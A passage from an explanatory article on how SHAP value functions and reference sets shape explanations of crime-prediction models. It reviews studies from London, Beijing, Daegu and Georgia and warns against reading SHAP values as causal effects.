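The word "interventional" refers to this intervention on the model's inputs. The values do not show what would happen if someone intervened in a street. The SHAP documentation may encourage that misreading by saying that this version handles dependent features by "the rules dictated by causal inference". Methods such as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) add assumptions about how the real features affect one another.

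In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view and regard the conditional values as the true ones. They warn that treating dependent features as independent "may give very wrong explanations". In one of their simulations, which used an XGBoost model with ten skewed, correlated features, the average error was 1.182 for the standard method that assumes independence, 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 0.199 for the best of their own methods.

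These errors are distances from the conditional values, so the simulation shows that the other methods estimate conditional values poorly. Someone who accepts Janzing's argument would not want to estimate those values. The simulation does show, however, that the choice of method can have large effects. Aas and colleagues also explained an XGBoost model of mortgage defaults, sorting its 28 features into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other group under their method and lowered it more than any other under the standard method.

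A related objection is that the interventional version runs the model on cases that could not exist. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) attributes this objection to Christopher Frye and colleagues. It clearly applies to crime models such as HunchLab, whose features included crime counts for the past 28 days and for the past 364. If an analyst keeps a busy cell's 28-day count of six burglaries and fills in the 364-day count from a quiet cell, the model may have to score a place with six burglaries in the past month and two in the past year. The trees will return a score, but no training case looked like that, so we can learn little from the score about any real place. A defender of the interventional version could reply that the model really would give that score, and that the aim is to explain the model.

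Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the question, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model on data from an American lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with the average value, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. For an applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's decision, the explanation should be "true to the model".

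In the second experiment, they used the model only as a means of learning about biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. An explanation that was "true to the data" worked better here, because the conditional ranking also gave credit to genes that the model had left out and so found more of the 40.

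Neither result is surprising. The loan model was linear, where an interventional SHAP value is the change in the score from setting that feature to its average, so the test closely matched the method. In the gene experiment, the researchers had built the causes into the simulation. That result does not show that conditional values can be used to find causes in data such as crime records, where some causes may be missing.

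Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting in which people use it, which is unhelpful for judging its impact on real populations. The objection has some force in policing, where the interventional SHAP value for income would be zero if a model never uses income, even though the model may still send most patrols to poor areas.

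Interventional values are best suited to explaining why the model produced a score, even though they rely on evaluating the model on unrealistic cases. Conditional values come closer to showing what is associated with crime. Few, if any, policy questions seem to call for path-dependent values, but they are fast to compute and need no reference set.

### Past crime, poverty and land use

These differences are larger with crime data because many of the features are correlated. Poor areas often have more recorded burglary, streets with many burglaries are usually next to others with many, and bars cluster in commercial districts that also have bus stops and few residents.

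The small burglary tree with the 28% leaf shows what this can do to a ranking. The path-dependent calculation gave 14 percentage points to the cell's own burglaries and 9 to its neighbours'. The other two versions need a fact that the tree does not record, namely how many of the 800 quiet cell-months also had three or more burglaries next door. Suppose it was 50. Then 100 of the 1,000 cell-months had busy neighbours, and the same 23 points divide as follows:

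| Value function | Cell's own burglaries | Neighbours' burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Interventional | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Conditional | 10.25 | 12.75 |

In the conditional version, the neighbours' burglaries rank first. If only the neighbours' burglaries are known, the expected prediction is 15.5%, because half of the cell-months with busy neighbours also had burglaries of their own. The interventional version gives only 8% at that step, because it assumes that the cell has the usual 20% chance of past burglaries. A newspaper could correctly report that the surrounding area matters most to the tree's prediction if it used the conditional version, or that the street's own history does if it used the interventional one.

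The same problem is more sensitive when it involves poverty. Suppose a model uses past burglaries but not poverty, and the two are correlated. A conditional explanation that includes poverty gives it some of the credit for the prediction, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the software scores people's income. An interventional explanation gives poverty zero credit, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the scores have nothing to do with poverty. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that predicted deaths without using body mass index. Including the index in the conditional explanation gave it credit and reduced the credit of the features that the model did use.

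Conditional values are also hard to estimate when there are many features. Few cells, if any, match a given cell on ten features at once, so analysts need a statistical model of how the features vary together, and different models give different estimates. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, the errors of their own methods ranged from 0.199 to 0.526.

They suggest grouping correlated features and reporting one total for each group. A crime analyst could combine all the counts of past burglary, for example, instead of discussing whether the 28-day count matters more than the 364-day count. This makes a chart easier to read and avoids arbitrary rankings within a group. The analyst still has to choose a value function, because groups can be correlated with each other. The mortgage customer's explanations had opposite signs even after grouping.

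### Compared with which places?

Interventional values also depend on the reference set. The analyst can choose the whole city, similar districts or even a single cell. Laberge and Pequignot describe the values as answers to contrastive questions, such as why a model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another. Choosing a different reference set therefore changes the question.

For the original model with R and B, the results for the cell with both features would be:

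| Reference set | Baseline | SHAP value of R | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Only cells with a late-night venue | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Only cells with neither feature | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The prediction is 9 in every row. The venue accounts for 1.7 of the extra predicted crimes when the cell is compared with the whole city, but for none when the comparison is with other nightlife areas, because those cells all have a venue too. A police chief dividing patrols across the city may want the first comparison, while the commander of a nightlife district may learn more from the second.

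The choice of reference set can also hide a feature's influence. If an agency explains the scores of poor neighbourhoods by comparing them with equally poor ones, poverty will get a value near zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Readers can't notice this from a chart that omits the reference set.

Path-dependent SHAP values always use the training data as the reference set, which can mislead readers if those data do not resemble the city. Because crime is rare, analysts sometimes train on a sample with extra crime cases. The baseline is then higher than the city's average risk, so a cell with slightly above-average risk could appear to be below average.

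Even reference cases drawn at random from the right area add some noise to SHAP values. The SHAP documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 of them. In the whole-city example, R's value would typically differ from 2.7 by about 0.3 with 100 randomly chosen cells and by about 0.1 with 1,000.

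## What have crime researchers reported from SHAP values?

Explanation methods are still a minor part of crime prediction research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Crime Prediction*, Ersoz, Ersoz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 142 studies and judged the use of these methods underdeveloped. In *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting short-term burglary predictions at micro-places*, a study of Ghent, Belgium, Khalfa, Theinert and Hardyns (2025) report that researchers who explain their predictions mostly use SHAP.

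The place-based studies follow similar steps. The researchers divide a city into areas, cells or street segments and count the crimes in each. They assemble features from maps, censuses, phone records or street photographs, train one or more models, and keep the most accurate, which is often a gradient-boosted tree model. They then calculate SHAP values for every area, rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value, and plot each feature against its SHAP values to look for curves and thresholds. Some also map the values to see where each feature affects the predictions most. The studies end with advice for police or planners. Most of these researchers use the model mainly to learn which features are associated with crime, rather than to forecast it.

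### Footfall and theft in London

Chen, Bowers and Cheng (2025), in *The impacts of specific place visitations on theft patterns*, studied which kinds of place have more theft when more people visit them. They counted thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing, in 4,835 small census areas of Greater London for each of the 24 months of 2020 and 2021. They measured visits from the phone locations of almost two million people, counting a visit when someone stayed within 50 metres of one spot for at least five minutes. They left out homes, workplaces and the hours from midnight to 6 a.m. They sorted the visits into nine types of place and averaged weekdays and weekends separately, which gave 18 features, the only information about the areas that the model used.

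They trained an XGBoost model on the 19 months to July 2021 and tested it on the last five months of that year. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in theft that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average everywhere. R² fell from 0.96 in the training months to 0.73 in the test months, which suggests that the trees, up to 13 tests deep, had partly fitted random variation.

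An R² of 0.73 on later months is still good, but hard to judge without a benchmark. The same areas appear in both periods, and areas with a lot of theft one year usually have a lot the next. A forecast that repeated each area's past count might also have done well, and Chen and colleagues give no such comparison. They also standardised the training and test months separately, so each period had an average of zero. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model could predict a citywide rise or fall in theft.

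Weekday visits to hotels, restaurants and bars had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.038, followed by weekend visits to the same places, at 0.030. Shops and tourist attractions also ranked high, and weekday visits to schools and health services ranked last. These values are measured in standard deviations of the theft counts, so even the top feature shifted predictions by an average of less than 4% of a standard deviation. In most areas, footfall is low and its SHAP values are close to zero. Near Oxford Circus, the predicted level of theft in February 2020 was 8.43 standard deviations above average. A few very busy areas may therefore largely determine the ranking.

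The order of the top two features is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues define the value function only as the model's prediction for a subset of features, without explaining how they filled in the features outside the subset. Weekday and weekend visits to the same restaurants are probably closely correlated, so another value function could reverse their order.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the SHAP values through the pandemic. For restaurants, shops and attractions, the average size of the values was highest in February 2020, fell to its lowest in April, during the first lockdown, and rose again as restrictions eased. For weekday restaurant visits, the largest values were in central London in February and in north-east outer London in April. They conclude that the impact of visits on theft changed with the restrictions.

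However, the model had no feature for the month or the lockdown. Two areas with the same 18 footfall figures get the same prediction and SHAP values, even if one area's figures are from February and the other's are from April. The SHAP values changed because footfall changed, so they cannot show whether a given number of visitors was associated with more or less theft during the lockdown than before it.

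### When a negative value does not mean protection

As in the example with street lights, the sign of a SHAP value depends on the feature's current value, so a negative SHAP value for visits may only mean that an area has few visitors. Chen and colleagues misread the sign, taking a positive value to mean that more visits raise predicted theft and a negative one to mean that more visits lower it. In the caption to their force plots, they explain the red bars as "more visitations meaning more thefts".

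Near Oxford Circus, weekday visits to transport sites fell from 6.25 standard deviations above average in February 2020 to 0.19 in April, and their SHAP value went from positive to negative. On the researchers' reading, passengers had begun to prevent theft. A simpler explanation is that crowds had raised the prediction and their absence lowered it. (The April figure is still slightly above average, but a few very busy areas pull the average up, so a near-average number of visits can lower a prediction.)

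In central Croydon, by contrast, weekend visits to transport sites fell from 3.77 to 0.32, and their SHAP value went from negative to positive. More visits may lower the model's prediction there. But the SHAP value of one feature can depend on the others, so the sign could also have changed because footfall at other kinds of place changed at the same time.

The main finding does not depend on this mistake. It comes from a summary plot that the researchers read correctly, in which most of the dots for high footfall lie to the right of zero. The mistake affects their discussion of individual areas, where they suggest that negative values may represent a protective effect of visitors.

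They base their policy advice on these local values, which they propose using as a "tailored tool for resource allocation" to decide which places need attention and to adjust patrols when circumstances change. In the limitations, they add that they had no data on police patrols and that the analysis "does not provide causal inferences". Yet the title and abstract use the word "impacts", and the abstract does not include the caveat.

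The same team later used the same phone data and method in *Disentangling the impacts of collective mobility of residents and non-residents on burglary* (Chen, Bowers and Cheng, 2026). They report that visits by non-residents and the time residents spent at home influenced predicted burglary more than how far residents travelled. They again present the results as a guide to "more targeted policing strategies".

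### Thresholds in Beijing

The London theft model had no information on past crime. Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *Nonlinear and spatially heterogeneous relationship between environmental factors and violent crime*, included past crime among 48 features, along with shops, transport, street layout, house prices and population. They divided the Beijing plain into 10,281 cells, each 750 metres wide. They counted 3,621 violent incidents in 2016–17 and 4,121 in 2018–19 from published court judgments, which cover only violence that led to a criminal case.

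The boosted model had 49 small trees. Trained on the earlier two years and tested on the later two, it had an R² of 0.698, 2.1 times that of a linear regression. The reported 24.7% fall in mean squared error is inconsistent with this, because a rise in R² from about 0.33 to 0.70 should normally cut the error by more than half. Boosting was more accurate on both measures, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

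Past violent crime in the same cell had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, at 44% of the total for all 48 features and 5.7 times the value for the next feature, the number of neighbourhood businesses. The numbers of residents, retail outlets, restaurants and housing compounds followed. The shares of men, young people and people with little education had values close to zero, and Zhang and Zhu conclude that it is unfair to regard these groups as likely offenders. Their conclusion may be right, but the SHAP values are weak evidence for it. If a group's presence were associated with more violence, the cell's past crime count would already reflect that, and the group's share of the population would add little to the model's predictions.

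The researchers plotted each feature against its SHAP values and sorted the curves into seven types. The number of residents, for instance, made almost no difference to predictions below 10,000 per cell, raised them steeply between 10,000 and 25,000, and added little beyond that.

Very little evidence supports some of the thresholds. The curve for past violence rises until about 15 incidents and then falls. There were 4,189 incidents in 2014–15, so at most 279 cells could have had 15 or more, and the actual number was probably far smaller. For the distance to the nearest bus stop, the fitted curve accounts for only 5% of the variation in the SHAP values.

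Zhang and Zhu nevertheless base advice on these curves. They recommend that planners keep some features below the level at which predicted violence climbs quickly, and that police strengthen security within a threshold distance of bus stops. They also warn against continuing to spend prevention resources where a feature is past the point where its curve flattens or turns down. Past violence has such a curve, so following this warning literally would move resources away from the cells with the most violence.

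They also grouped cells with similar SHAP values into six types of area and advised police to focus on the main sources of risk in each. They described one type, which covers 0.5% of the study area, as driven by hotels, car parks, offices and poorer housing. In those cells, past violent crime added 1.433 to the average prediction and hotels added 0.013. The features in the description distinguish these cells from the other types, but a police commander could easily take them for the largest contributors.

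In *The Long-Term Theft Prediction in Beijing Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to theft. Boosted trees again predicted best, and they identified six types of curve and six types of area. They advise policymakers to choose prevention measures according to each cell's type. Zhang and Zhu, more cautiously, propose that future research combine machine learning with experiments or quasi-experiments to move from correlation to causation.

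### Street photographs and camera sites

Other researchers use smaller units and look at what a pedestrian would see. In an early example, *Modeling the Effect of Streetscape Environment on Crime Using Street View Images*, Xie, Liu and Yue (2022) studied 84,025 thefts and robberies in public places on 2,930 street segments of a large coastal city in China. They used image-recognition software to count people and street lamps in 518,876 street photographs and to measure how much of each picture showed trees, walls or buildings. They then trained an XGBoost model and explained it with SHAP.

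The number of people on the street contributed more to the predictions than any other feature taken from the photographs. Criminologists disagree about whether passers-by attract thieves or deter them, and in this model more people mostly went with more crime. The contribution was larger on longer streets and on streets with more "crime generators", places such as stations that draw crowds. Part of this pattern may come from how Xie and colleagues counted people. They took photographs every 10 metres and added up the people in all of them, so a longer street tends to have a higher count, and it also has more room for crime.

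Lee, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing non-linearities and threshold effects between street-level built environments and local crime*, used similar photographs of Santa Ana, California. Their neural network predicted future crime better than negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts. Most street features had non-linear or threshold relationships with crime that an ordinary regression would easily miss. TreeSHAP does not work on neural networks, so the researchers needed other methods to explain theirs.

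*Correlation analysis between urban environment features and crime occurrence* (2025), a study of Daegu in South Korea, has the most concrete use of a model. The researchers compared the locations of 373,387 crime reports with 370,000 random points. XGBoost distinguished the two with 89.7% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers used SHAP to identify the most influential features, and used the model's map of predicted crime to judge whether existing security cameras were well placed and where the city needed new ones.

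The accuracy may be high partly because the task was easy. A random point can land on a hillside or in a field, where there is hardly anyone to commit a crime or report one. The features included the number of people present and the amount they spent by card, so a model could do well by identifying where people go. Camera planners have the harder problem of choosing between busy streets.

### People on parole in Georgia

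Another problem in SHAP studies of individuals is when each feature became known. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used records of 25,835 people released on parole in the American state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015 to predict who would commit another crime within three years. Of these people, 58% did. On the 7,807 people held back for testing, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for LASSO, a form of regression that drops the least useful features.

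The number of jobs a person held per year was among the five features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. More jobs generally went with higher predicted risk, which the researchers think could reflect instability in a person's life. The plot also showed an interaction between jobs per year and time employed. Among people with few jobs per year, those employed on less than half of their days on parole had higher SHAP values.

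The researchers present their models as relevant to parole decisions, but both features describe employment during parole, which a parole board could not have known when it made its decision. They may also partly result from reoffending, because someone arrested for a new crime can lose their job. An officer supervising people already on parole might have some of this information, but only for the period so far.

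Ingram and colleagues also coloured their summary plot by whether the model predicted reoffending rather than, as is usual, by whether the feature was high or low. Positive SHAP values for jobs per year appear mostly in the colour for predicted reoffending, which is almost inevitable because positive values by definition raise the prediction. A reader has to check the dependence plot to see whether many jobs or few raised it.

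### What recurs from city to city

The place-based studies agree more than their different data might suggest:

| Study | Crime and place | Leading features |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (theft) | Theft from the person, London | Visits to hotels, restaurants and bars |
| Chen and colleagues (burglary) | Burglary, London | Visits by non-residents, residents' time at home |
| Zhang and Zhu | Violent crime, Beijing | Past violent crime, then neighbourhood businesses and residents |
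| Xie and colleagues | Street theft and robbery, a Chinese coastal city | People on the street (among features from photographs) |

Crime is higher where there are more people, and where there was more crime before. Pickpockets, for example, need people to steal from. Both findings were known before SHAP and can be reached without it. In their work on New York, Kadar and Pletikosa used older measures of importance, which also ranked census data and the number of taxi pick-ups and drop-offs highly.

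The choice of features largely determines which of the two patterns comes first. All 18 features in the London theft model measured footfall, so some kind of footfall had to rank highest. The Beijing model included past crime, which ranked far above everything else. If Chen and colleagues had added last year's thefts to their model, restaurants might have ranked much lower, even though the crimes themselves would have been the same.

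The choice of outcome has a similar effect. These models predict the number of crimes, not the risk to each visitor. Suppose one area has 10,000 visits and 10 thefts in a month, and another has 1,000 visits and 2 thefts. A model of theft counts will predict more thefts in the first area, and its SHAP values will attribute this to the crowds, although a visitor to the second area is twice as likely to have a phone or wallet stolen. A police force deciding where to send officers may care more about the count, while a person deciding where to be careful should care more about the risk per visit.

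In London, restaurants, bars and hotels ranked above shops and stations, which also attract crowds. Chen and colleagues suggest that thieves look for the belongings of restaurant, bar and hotel customers. This is a more specific claim than that theft is more common where there are more people, but no other study in the table measured visits to each type of place in the same way, so there is little to compare it with.

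Differences between rankings are harder to interpret, because the choice of algorithm alone can produce them. In *A Comparative Analysis of Multiple Methods* (2023), a study of one type of crime in Chicago, five algorithms had four different leading features: whether the incident was domestic (for two algorithms), the block, the type of location, and whether the day was a Friday. If two cities have different leading features, the cause may be the cities themselves, the available data or the algorithm.

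### What the values add to a regression

A simple regression gives each feature one coefficient, which applies everywhere and at every level. In the Beijing SHAP plot, the curve for residents is flat, then steep, then flat again, and a single coefficient would average the three parts. A regression can represent such a curve, but the researcher has to specify its form in advance, for example by adding a squared term. Tree models learn the cut-off points from the data, and SHAP plots show them. The same is true of interactions, such as the one between jobs and days employed in Georgia.

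Regression can usually show the directions of the main relationships without SHAP. In Georgia, the LASSO coefficient for days employed was −1.57, so the estimated odds of reoffending for someone employed on every day of parole were about a fifth of those for someone never employed, other features being equal. The coefficient for jobs per year was 0.47, or about 60% higher odds for each additional job. Both directions match those in the XGBoost model. Zhang and Zhu also ran ordinary and negative binomial regressions, and report that machine learning broadly reproduced the regression results and added the curves and local differences.

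They also prefer boosted trees because, they say, correlated features do not cause problems for these models. That is largely true of the predictions but not of the explanations, since the split of credit between correlated features depends on the trees and the value function. A regression has the same difficulty, but readers can see it in the wide margins of error around the coefficients. SHAP values come with no margins of error unless the researcher adds them, for instance by retraining the model many times on resampled data.

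The studies are most reliable as descriptions of their own models. When a model predicts later months or years well, as in London and Beijing, it is probably using some real patterns in recorded crime, but this does not confirm any single SHAP curve or feature ranking. Kadar and Pletikosa warned in 2018 that the features most useful to their model do "not necessarily best explain crime levels". Some later studies use stronger words, such as "impacts" or "effect", in their titles, and several use their results to give advice on patrols, planning or cameras.

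Treating the results as hypotheses would be more cautious. The London ranking suggests that thefts in restaurant districts should fall if venues give customers somewhere safe to keep their bags. Researchers could test this by introducing the measure in some districts and not in others. The Beijing curve suggests that violence should rise more in a cell that grows from 10,000 to 25,000 residents than in one that grows from 25,000 to 40,000. Researchers could check this with later data from Beijing or another city.

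## Would changing a feature with a large SHAP value change crime?

People who use SHAP values to advise police or planners usually assume that changing a feature would change both the model's prediction and the amount of crime. An analyst can check the effect on the prediction by rerunning the model with a different value for the feature. Checking the effect on crime requires evidence from outside the model, because the training data show which streets had more crime but not what would have happened if someone had changed those streets.

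### Changing the prediction

A positive SHAP value does not guarantee that removing the feature would lower the prediction. Suppose a model predicts 4 crimes a year for any cell with a bar, a takeaway or both, and none for other cells. Half of the cells have a bar and, independently, half have a takeaway, so the baseline is 3. In a cell with both, the bar and the takeaway each have a SHAP value of +0.5. If the bar closes, the prediction stays at 4 because the cell still has a takeaway.

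The cut-off points in trees can also leave a prediction unchanged when a feature changes. If the trees only test whether a cell had three or more past burglaries, cutting that number from nine to four would be a real achievement but would not change the prediction.

Even rerunning the model with one feature changed can mislead, because the other features keep their old values. Closing a bar usually means fewer people on the street, but a rerun that changes only the bar leaves the footfall feature as it was. Using interventional SHAP values for causal reasoning assumes that someone could change each feature independently of the others, as Sarpong and Commey note, but this is rarely possible in a city.

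### A venue that causes no thefts

A model can also respond strongly to a feature that has no effect on crime. Suppose half of a city's 1,000 streets are busy. Crowds attract pickpockets, so each busy street has 2 thefts a month and each quiet street has none. Late-night venues don't cause any thefts, but they tend to open where people already are, so 90% of busy streets have them and only 10% of quiet streets do.

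| Type of street | Streets | Thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, with a venue | 450 | 900 |
| Busy, no venue | 50 | 100 |
| Quiet, with a venue | 50 | 0 |
| Quiet, no venue | 450 | 0 |

Nobody has measured how busy the streets are, so the model's only feature is whether a street has a venue. The 500 streets with a venue had 900 thefts, or 1.8 per street, and the 500 without one had 100, or 0.2 per street. The model predicts these two averages. The baseline is 1, so a venue has a SHAP value of +0.8.

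If the council closes all 500 venues, the model will predict 0.2 thefts for every street, or 200 in total instead of 1,000. But if the streets stay as busy as before, there will still be 1,000 thefts. Busyness is a confounder, something that affects both a feature and crime, so the two move together without one causing the other.

There is no error in the model or in the SHAP calculation. The predictions, with an R² of 0.64, are the best possible from this feature, and data on more streets would not change them. Another value function would not help either, because the venue is the only feature and SHAP assigns it the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline.

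Measuring busyness could solve the problem. A model that used this measure correctly would not use venues in its predictions, so a venue's interventional SHAP value would be zero. However, its conditional SHAP value on a busy street would still be +0.4.

Crime researchers can rarely measure every confounder. The London theft model, for instance, used only footfall data. If people carry more valuables in restaurant districts, or watch them less closely, the SHAP values for restaurant visits could partly reflect that difference.

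### A real cause that gets no credit

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real cause because its SHAP value is zero. Suppose that in March the street lamps fail on a randomly chosen half of a city's streets, and the council repairs them all by April. Burglaries occur that March on 80% of the dark streets and 20% of the lit ones. Burglars return to places where they succeeded, so in April burglaries occur on exactly the same streets as in March.

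A model predicts whether a street will have a burglary in April from two features, whether its lamps failed in March and whether it had a burglary in March. It uses only the burglary feature, because the lamps add no information once the March burglaries are known. For a street with both a lamp failure and a burglary, the prediction is 1 against a baseline of 0.5, and the interventional SHAP values are +0.5 for the burglary and zero for the lamps. Yet working lamps would have cut the street's risk of an April burglary from 80% to 20%.

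The March burglary is a mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect. Many crime models include past crime, which can mediate almost anything that affects crime slowly. Past violence dominated the ranking in the Beijing model, but that does not show that the other features matter little, since some of them may have contributed to the past violence.

If past crime were left out of the model, SHAP would attribute part of the prediction to the lamps. A model with only the lamp feature would predict 0.8 for streets where the lamps failed and 0.2 for the rest, and a failure would have a SHAP value of +0.3. But past crime also carries information about unmeasured factors, such as how busy a street is. Leaving it out could reveal an effect that the lamps have through past crime, but also make the venues appear to have an effect that they don't have.

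### When crime attracts the cameras

Cities tend to put cameras and patrols where crime is high, so crime affects these features as well as being affected by them. Suppose that without cameras, 200 streets would have 10 robberies a year each, and 800 would have 2 each. The city installs cameras on the 200 streets with more robberies, and they prevent 2 robberies a year on each street.

A model whose only feature is cameras would predict 8 robberies for streets with them and 2 for streets without. The baseline is 3.2, so cameras have a SHAP value of +4.8 on streets that have them. Someone who interpreted the SHAP values as causal effects might remove the cameras, expecting to prevent 6 robberies per street, but robberies on each street would rise from 8 to 10.

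Adding more features would not necessarily solve this. Every high-crime street has cameras and no other street does, so there is no similar street without cameras for comparison. The Daegu study avoids this mistake by using predicted crime to judge where cameras should go, but it cannot show how much crime a new camera would prevent.

Other common features can also be consequences of crime. HunchLab used rents, vacant homes and the distance to police stations. Crime may lower rents and drive residents away, and a city may have built its stations near high-crime areas. Patrols can also increase recorded crime because officers record the offences they find.

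### A warning from one of SHAP's inventors

SHAP's own documentation includes a warning against reading SHAP values as effects. Its five authors, from Microsoft, include SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a company that sells subscriptions. They wrote the rules that determined who renewed, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They then trained an XGBoost model on eight features and compared its SHAP values with those effects:

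| Feature | What higher values go with, according to SHAP | True effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Fewer renewals | Slightly more renewals |
| Advertising spending | More renewals | None |
| Bugs reported | More renewals | None |
| Sales calls | More renewals, but too few | More renewals |
| State of the economy | More renewals | More renewals, as SHAP shows |

In a model predicting whether customers would renew, the top three features by mean absolute SHAP value were discounts, advertising and bug reports, and the SHAP values were misleading about the effects of all three. Encountering a bug made renewal less likely, but customers who needed the product more both reported more bugs and were more likely to renew, and the model had no data on need. Sales calls did affect renewal, but partly through the customer's interactions with the company, a separate feature to which SHAP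 assigned much of the credit.

Discounts are the closest parallel to policing. The sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who seemed least interested, just as police send patrols to the places with the most crime. The discounts made customers somewhat more likely to renew, but those who received them were still less likely to renew than other customers.

Advertising is a more surprising case because its confounders were all features of the model. The company's advertising spending depended on how much a customer used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. But advertising summarised both in one number, and XGBoost favours simple models, so it relied partly on advertising instead of the real causes. A boosted model can therefore attribute a confounder's effect to another feature even when the confounder is measured.

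Dillon and colleagues also explain that a causal reading can hold only if the feature is independent of the other features in the model and of any unmeasured confounders. In their simulation, the state of the economy met both conditions. They say that features of interest rarely meet them naturally, but that a feature can if an experimenter set its values. A SHAP plot can help check the first condition if it also shows which features carry overlapping information. Checking for unmeasured confounders requires knowledge of the subject.

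### Tests with known answers

A single simulation can show that a mistake is possible, but not how often it occurs. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) created 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, how closely the features were correlated, and the number of curved relationships and interactions. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate of many models and explained it with SHAP and LIME, a post hoc method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it.

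They tested direction by raising or lowering one feature at a time and checking whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. This avoids the London study's mistake of reading a direction from the sign of a single SHAP value. They tested strength by ranking the features by mean absolute SHAP value and comparing this with the ranking from applying SHAP to the true process that generated the data.

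On average, the explanations did well on both tests, and SHAP was better than LIME at recovering direction. But some results were much worse than average, even for accurate models. In the worst datasets, the correlation between the two rankings fell to about 0.5 for SHAP (1 is a perfect match). With five features, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that SHAP ranks them B, D, A, C, E when the correct order is A, B, C, D, E.

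More accurate models had more reliable explanations. When accuracy was 5 percentage points higher, the direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 higher. Correlation between features, which is common in crime data, reduced reliability more than any other property of the data.

These tests were also easier than working with real crime data because Wang and colleagues generated each outcome from the features themselves, so there was no hidden confounder like busyness. Their results show how well SHAP recovers relationships when the model has the relevant features, and it could do worse on crime data.

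They also trained ten models of nearly equal accuracy on each dataset and compared their SHAP rankings. The more the ten rankings agreed, the closer they tended to be to the true one, with a correlation of 0.79. For direction, the correlation was only 0.33. A crime analyst could use disagreement between models as a warning sign, but this check would not detect a hidden confounder. In the theft example, accurate models would all rank venues as important.

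Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world rather than just about the model. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

### Adding causal knowledge to SHAP

Several researchers have tried to repair SHAP by adding information about what causes what. Such information usually takes the form of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Their methods differ in what they change and what they need:

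| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values (2019) | Known causes always join before their effects | A full or partial order of causes |
| Causal Shapley values (2020) | Unknown features take the values they would have if someone set the known ones | A full or partial order, and which groups of features share a hidden cause |
| Causal SHAP (2025) | Features get more credit if their estimated effects are larger | Data with no hidden causes, from which software infers the graph |
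| cc-Shapley (2026) | Scores a feature's link with the real outcome while setting the other features | A full causal graph with no hidden confounders |

In the lamp example, ordinary interventional SHAP gave the burglary the whole 0.5 gap for a street with a lamp failure and a burglary in March. Asymmetric Shapley values always put the lamps first because they failed before the burglary. Knowing about the failure raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, so the lamps get +0.3 and the burglary gets the other +0.2. Causal Shapley values average over both orders. The lamps add 0.3 if they come first and nothing if they come last, so they get +0.15 and the burglary gets +0.35.

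*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) tests its method on census data, with a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The method placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it was associated with several of the later features. The method drops Shapley's symmetry axiom, so two features that carry the same information can get different credit. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage when one feature is known to cause the other.

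*Causal Shapley Values* uses an XGBoost model of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. The model predicted just over 6,000 hires for each of two days, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13°C. Ordinary interventional Shapley values explained both predictions in much the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13°C is cool for October but warm for December. To calculate them, the researchers had to specify that season affects the weather, which is an uncontroversial assumption. They did not know how temperature, wind and humidity affect one another, so they treated those features as a group.

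Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, tried to infer the graph from data so that experts wouldn't have to supply it. Their software starts with a link between every pair of features and removes a link if the two features are independent once other features are held constant. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. In simulated data where smoking and stress caused both lung cancer and coffee drinking, a standard version of SHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95, while Causal SHAP correctly gave it zero.

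On real medical data, Ng and colleagues' ranking improved prediction only slightly. They added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, the average AUC was 0.8594 with their ranking and 0.8589 with the best alternative. For colorectal cancer, it was 0.6271 and 0.6263. These differences are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The test also measures how useful the features are for prediction, not whether they cause the disease.

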